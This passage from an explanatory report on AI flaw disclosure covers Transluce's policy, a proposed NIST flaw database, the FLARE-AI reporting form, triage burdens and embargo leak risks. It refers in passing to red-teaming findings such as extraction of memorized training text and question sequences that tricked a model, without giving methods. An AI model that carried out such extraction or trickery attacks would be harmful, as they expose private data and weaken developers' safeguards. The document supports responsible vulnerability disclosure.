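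Transluce, which tests AI systems, has its own *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, under which it gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities and puts most problems with model behavior in a separate category. To count as a security vulnerability, a flaw must, among other conditions, have a specific, feasible technical fix. A leak of training text would be a borderline case, because a developer could add a filter within weeks but might not be able to retrain the model in that time.

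A US bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards for flaw reports and keep a central database, according to El Destape's *La herramienta que las tecnológicas no quieren que conozcas*. The bill might give developers a reason to take part that a voluntary form does not.

### Vague reports, triage costs and publicity

Developers complain that many reports are useless to them. Before the OLMo event, Axios' *The search for a new way to report AI model flaws* (2024) noted that companies often heard about problems that didn't scale, such as a hard-to-guess series of questions that tricked a model once. The DEF CON panel's experience supports the complaint, but several participants learned to produce good evidence once somebody explained the standard. Reporters would learn some of the same lesson if they had to fill in a frequency field. FLARE-AI leaves that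 field optional to keep the form short, so developers will still receive single transcripts. These aren't always worthless, since the August 2023 transcripts of ChatGPT's odd output were single examples of a serious flaw.

The effort of sorting reports is a stronger objection. McGregor and colleagues compare judging each report to a small peer review, and they had experts present. AI tools now let people write plausible reports with almost no effort. Apple has limited how many bug reports a researcher can submit after a flood of poor AI-generated ones, according to The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported*. The limit stopped an Italian startup from reporting a serious flaw.

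Zhu and colleagues estimate that sending one report to a dozen developers would save the finder a day or more of filling in forms. But each of those companies would then have to check the same report. A center that checked each report once before passing it on would solve this, but it would need paid staff. FLARE-AI can't do this alone because it doesn't store reports centrally. McGregor and colleagues would filter reports by the sender's track record, which works badly with the anonymous reporting that the 2025 proposal recommends. Extraction reports, at least, are fairly easy to check automatically.

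Wider reporting could still give attackers more chances to learn of a flaw. If each recipient independently has a 2% chance of leaking a report during the embargo, sending it to 12 recipients instead of one raises the risk of a leak from 2% to about 22% (1 − 0.98¹²). Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that collecting reports in one place would create a target for attackers, which is partly why their system doesn't store them.

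Keeping a flaw within one company is also less effective than it used to be. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a critical flaw in an online store that 11 people reported within six weeks, and a five-day embargo on a Linux flaw that failed within hours because others had independently found the same type of flaw. If attackers are likely to find a flaw anyway, secrecy puts the developers who haven't heard about it at a disadvantage. That is a reason to tell all the affected developers quickly and keep the embargo short, though a weaker one for memorized text, which takes developers far longer to remove.
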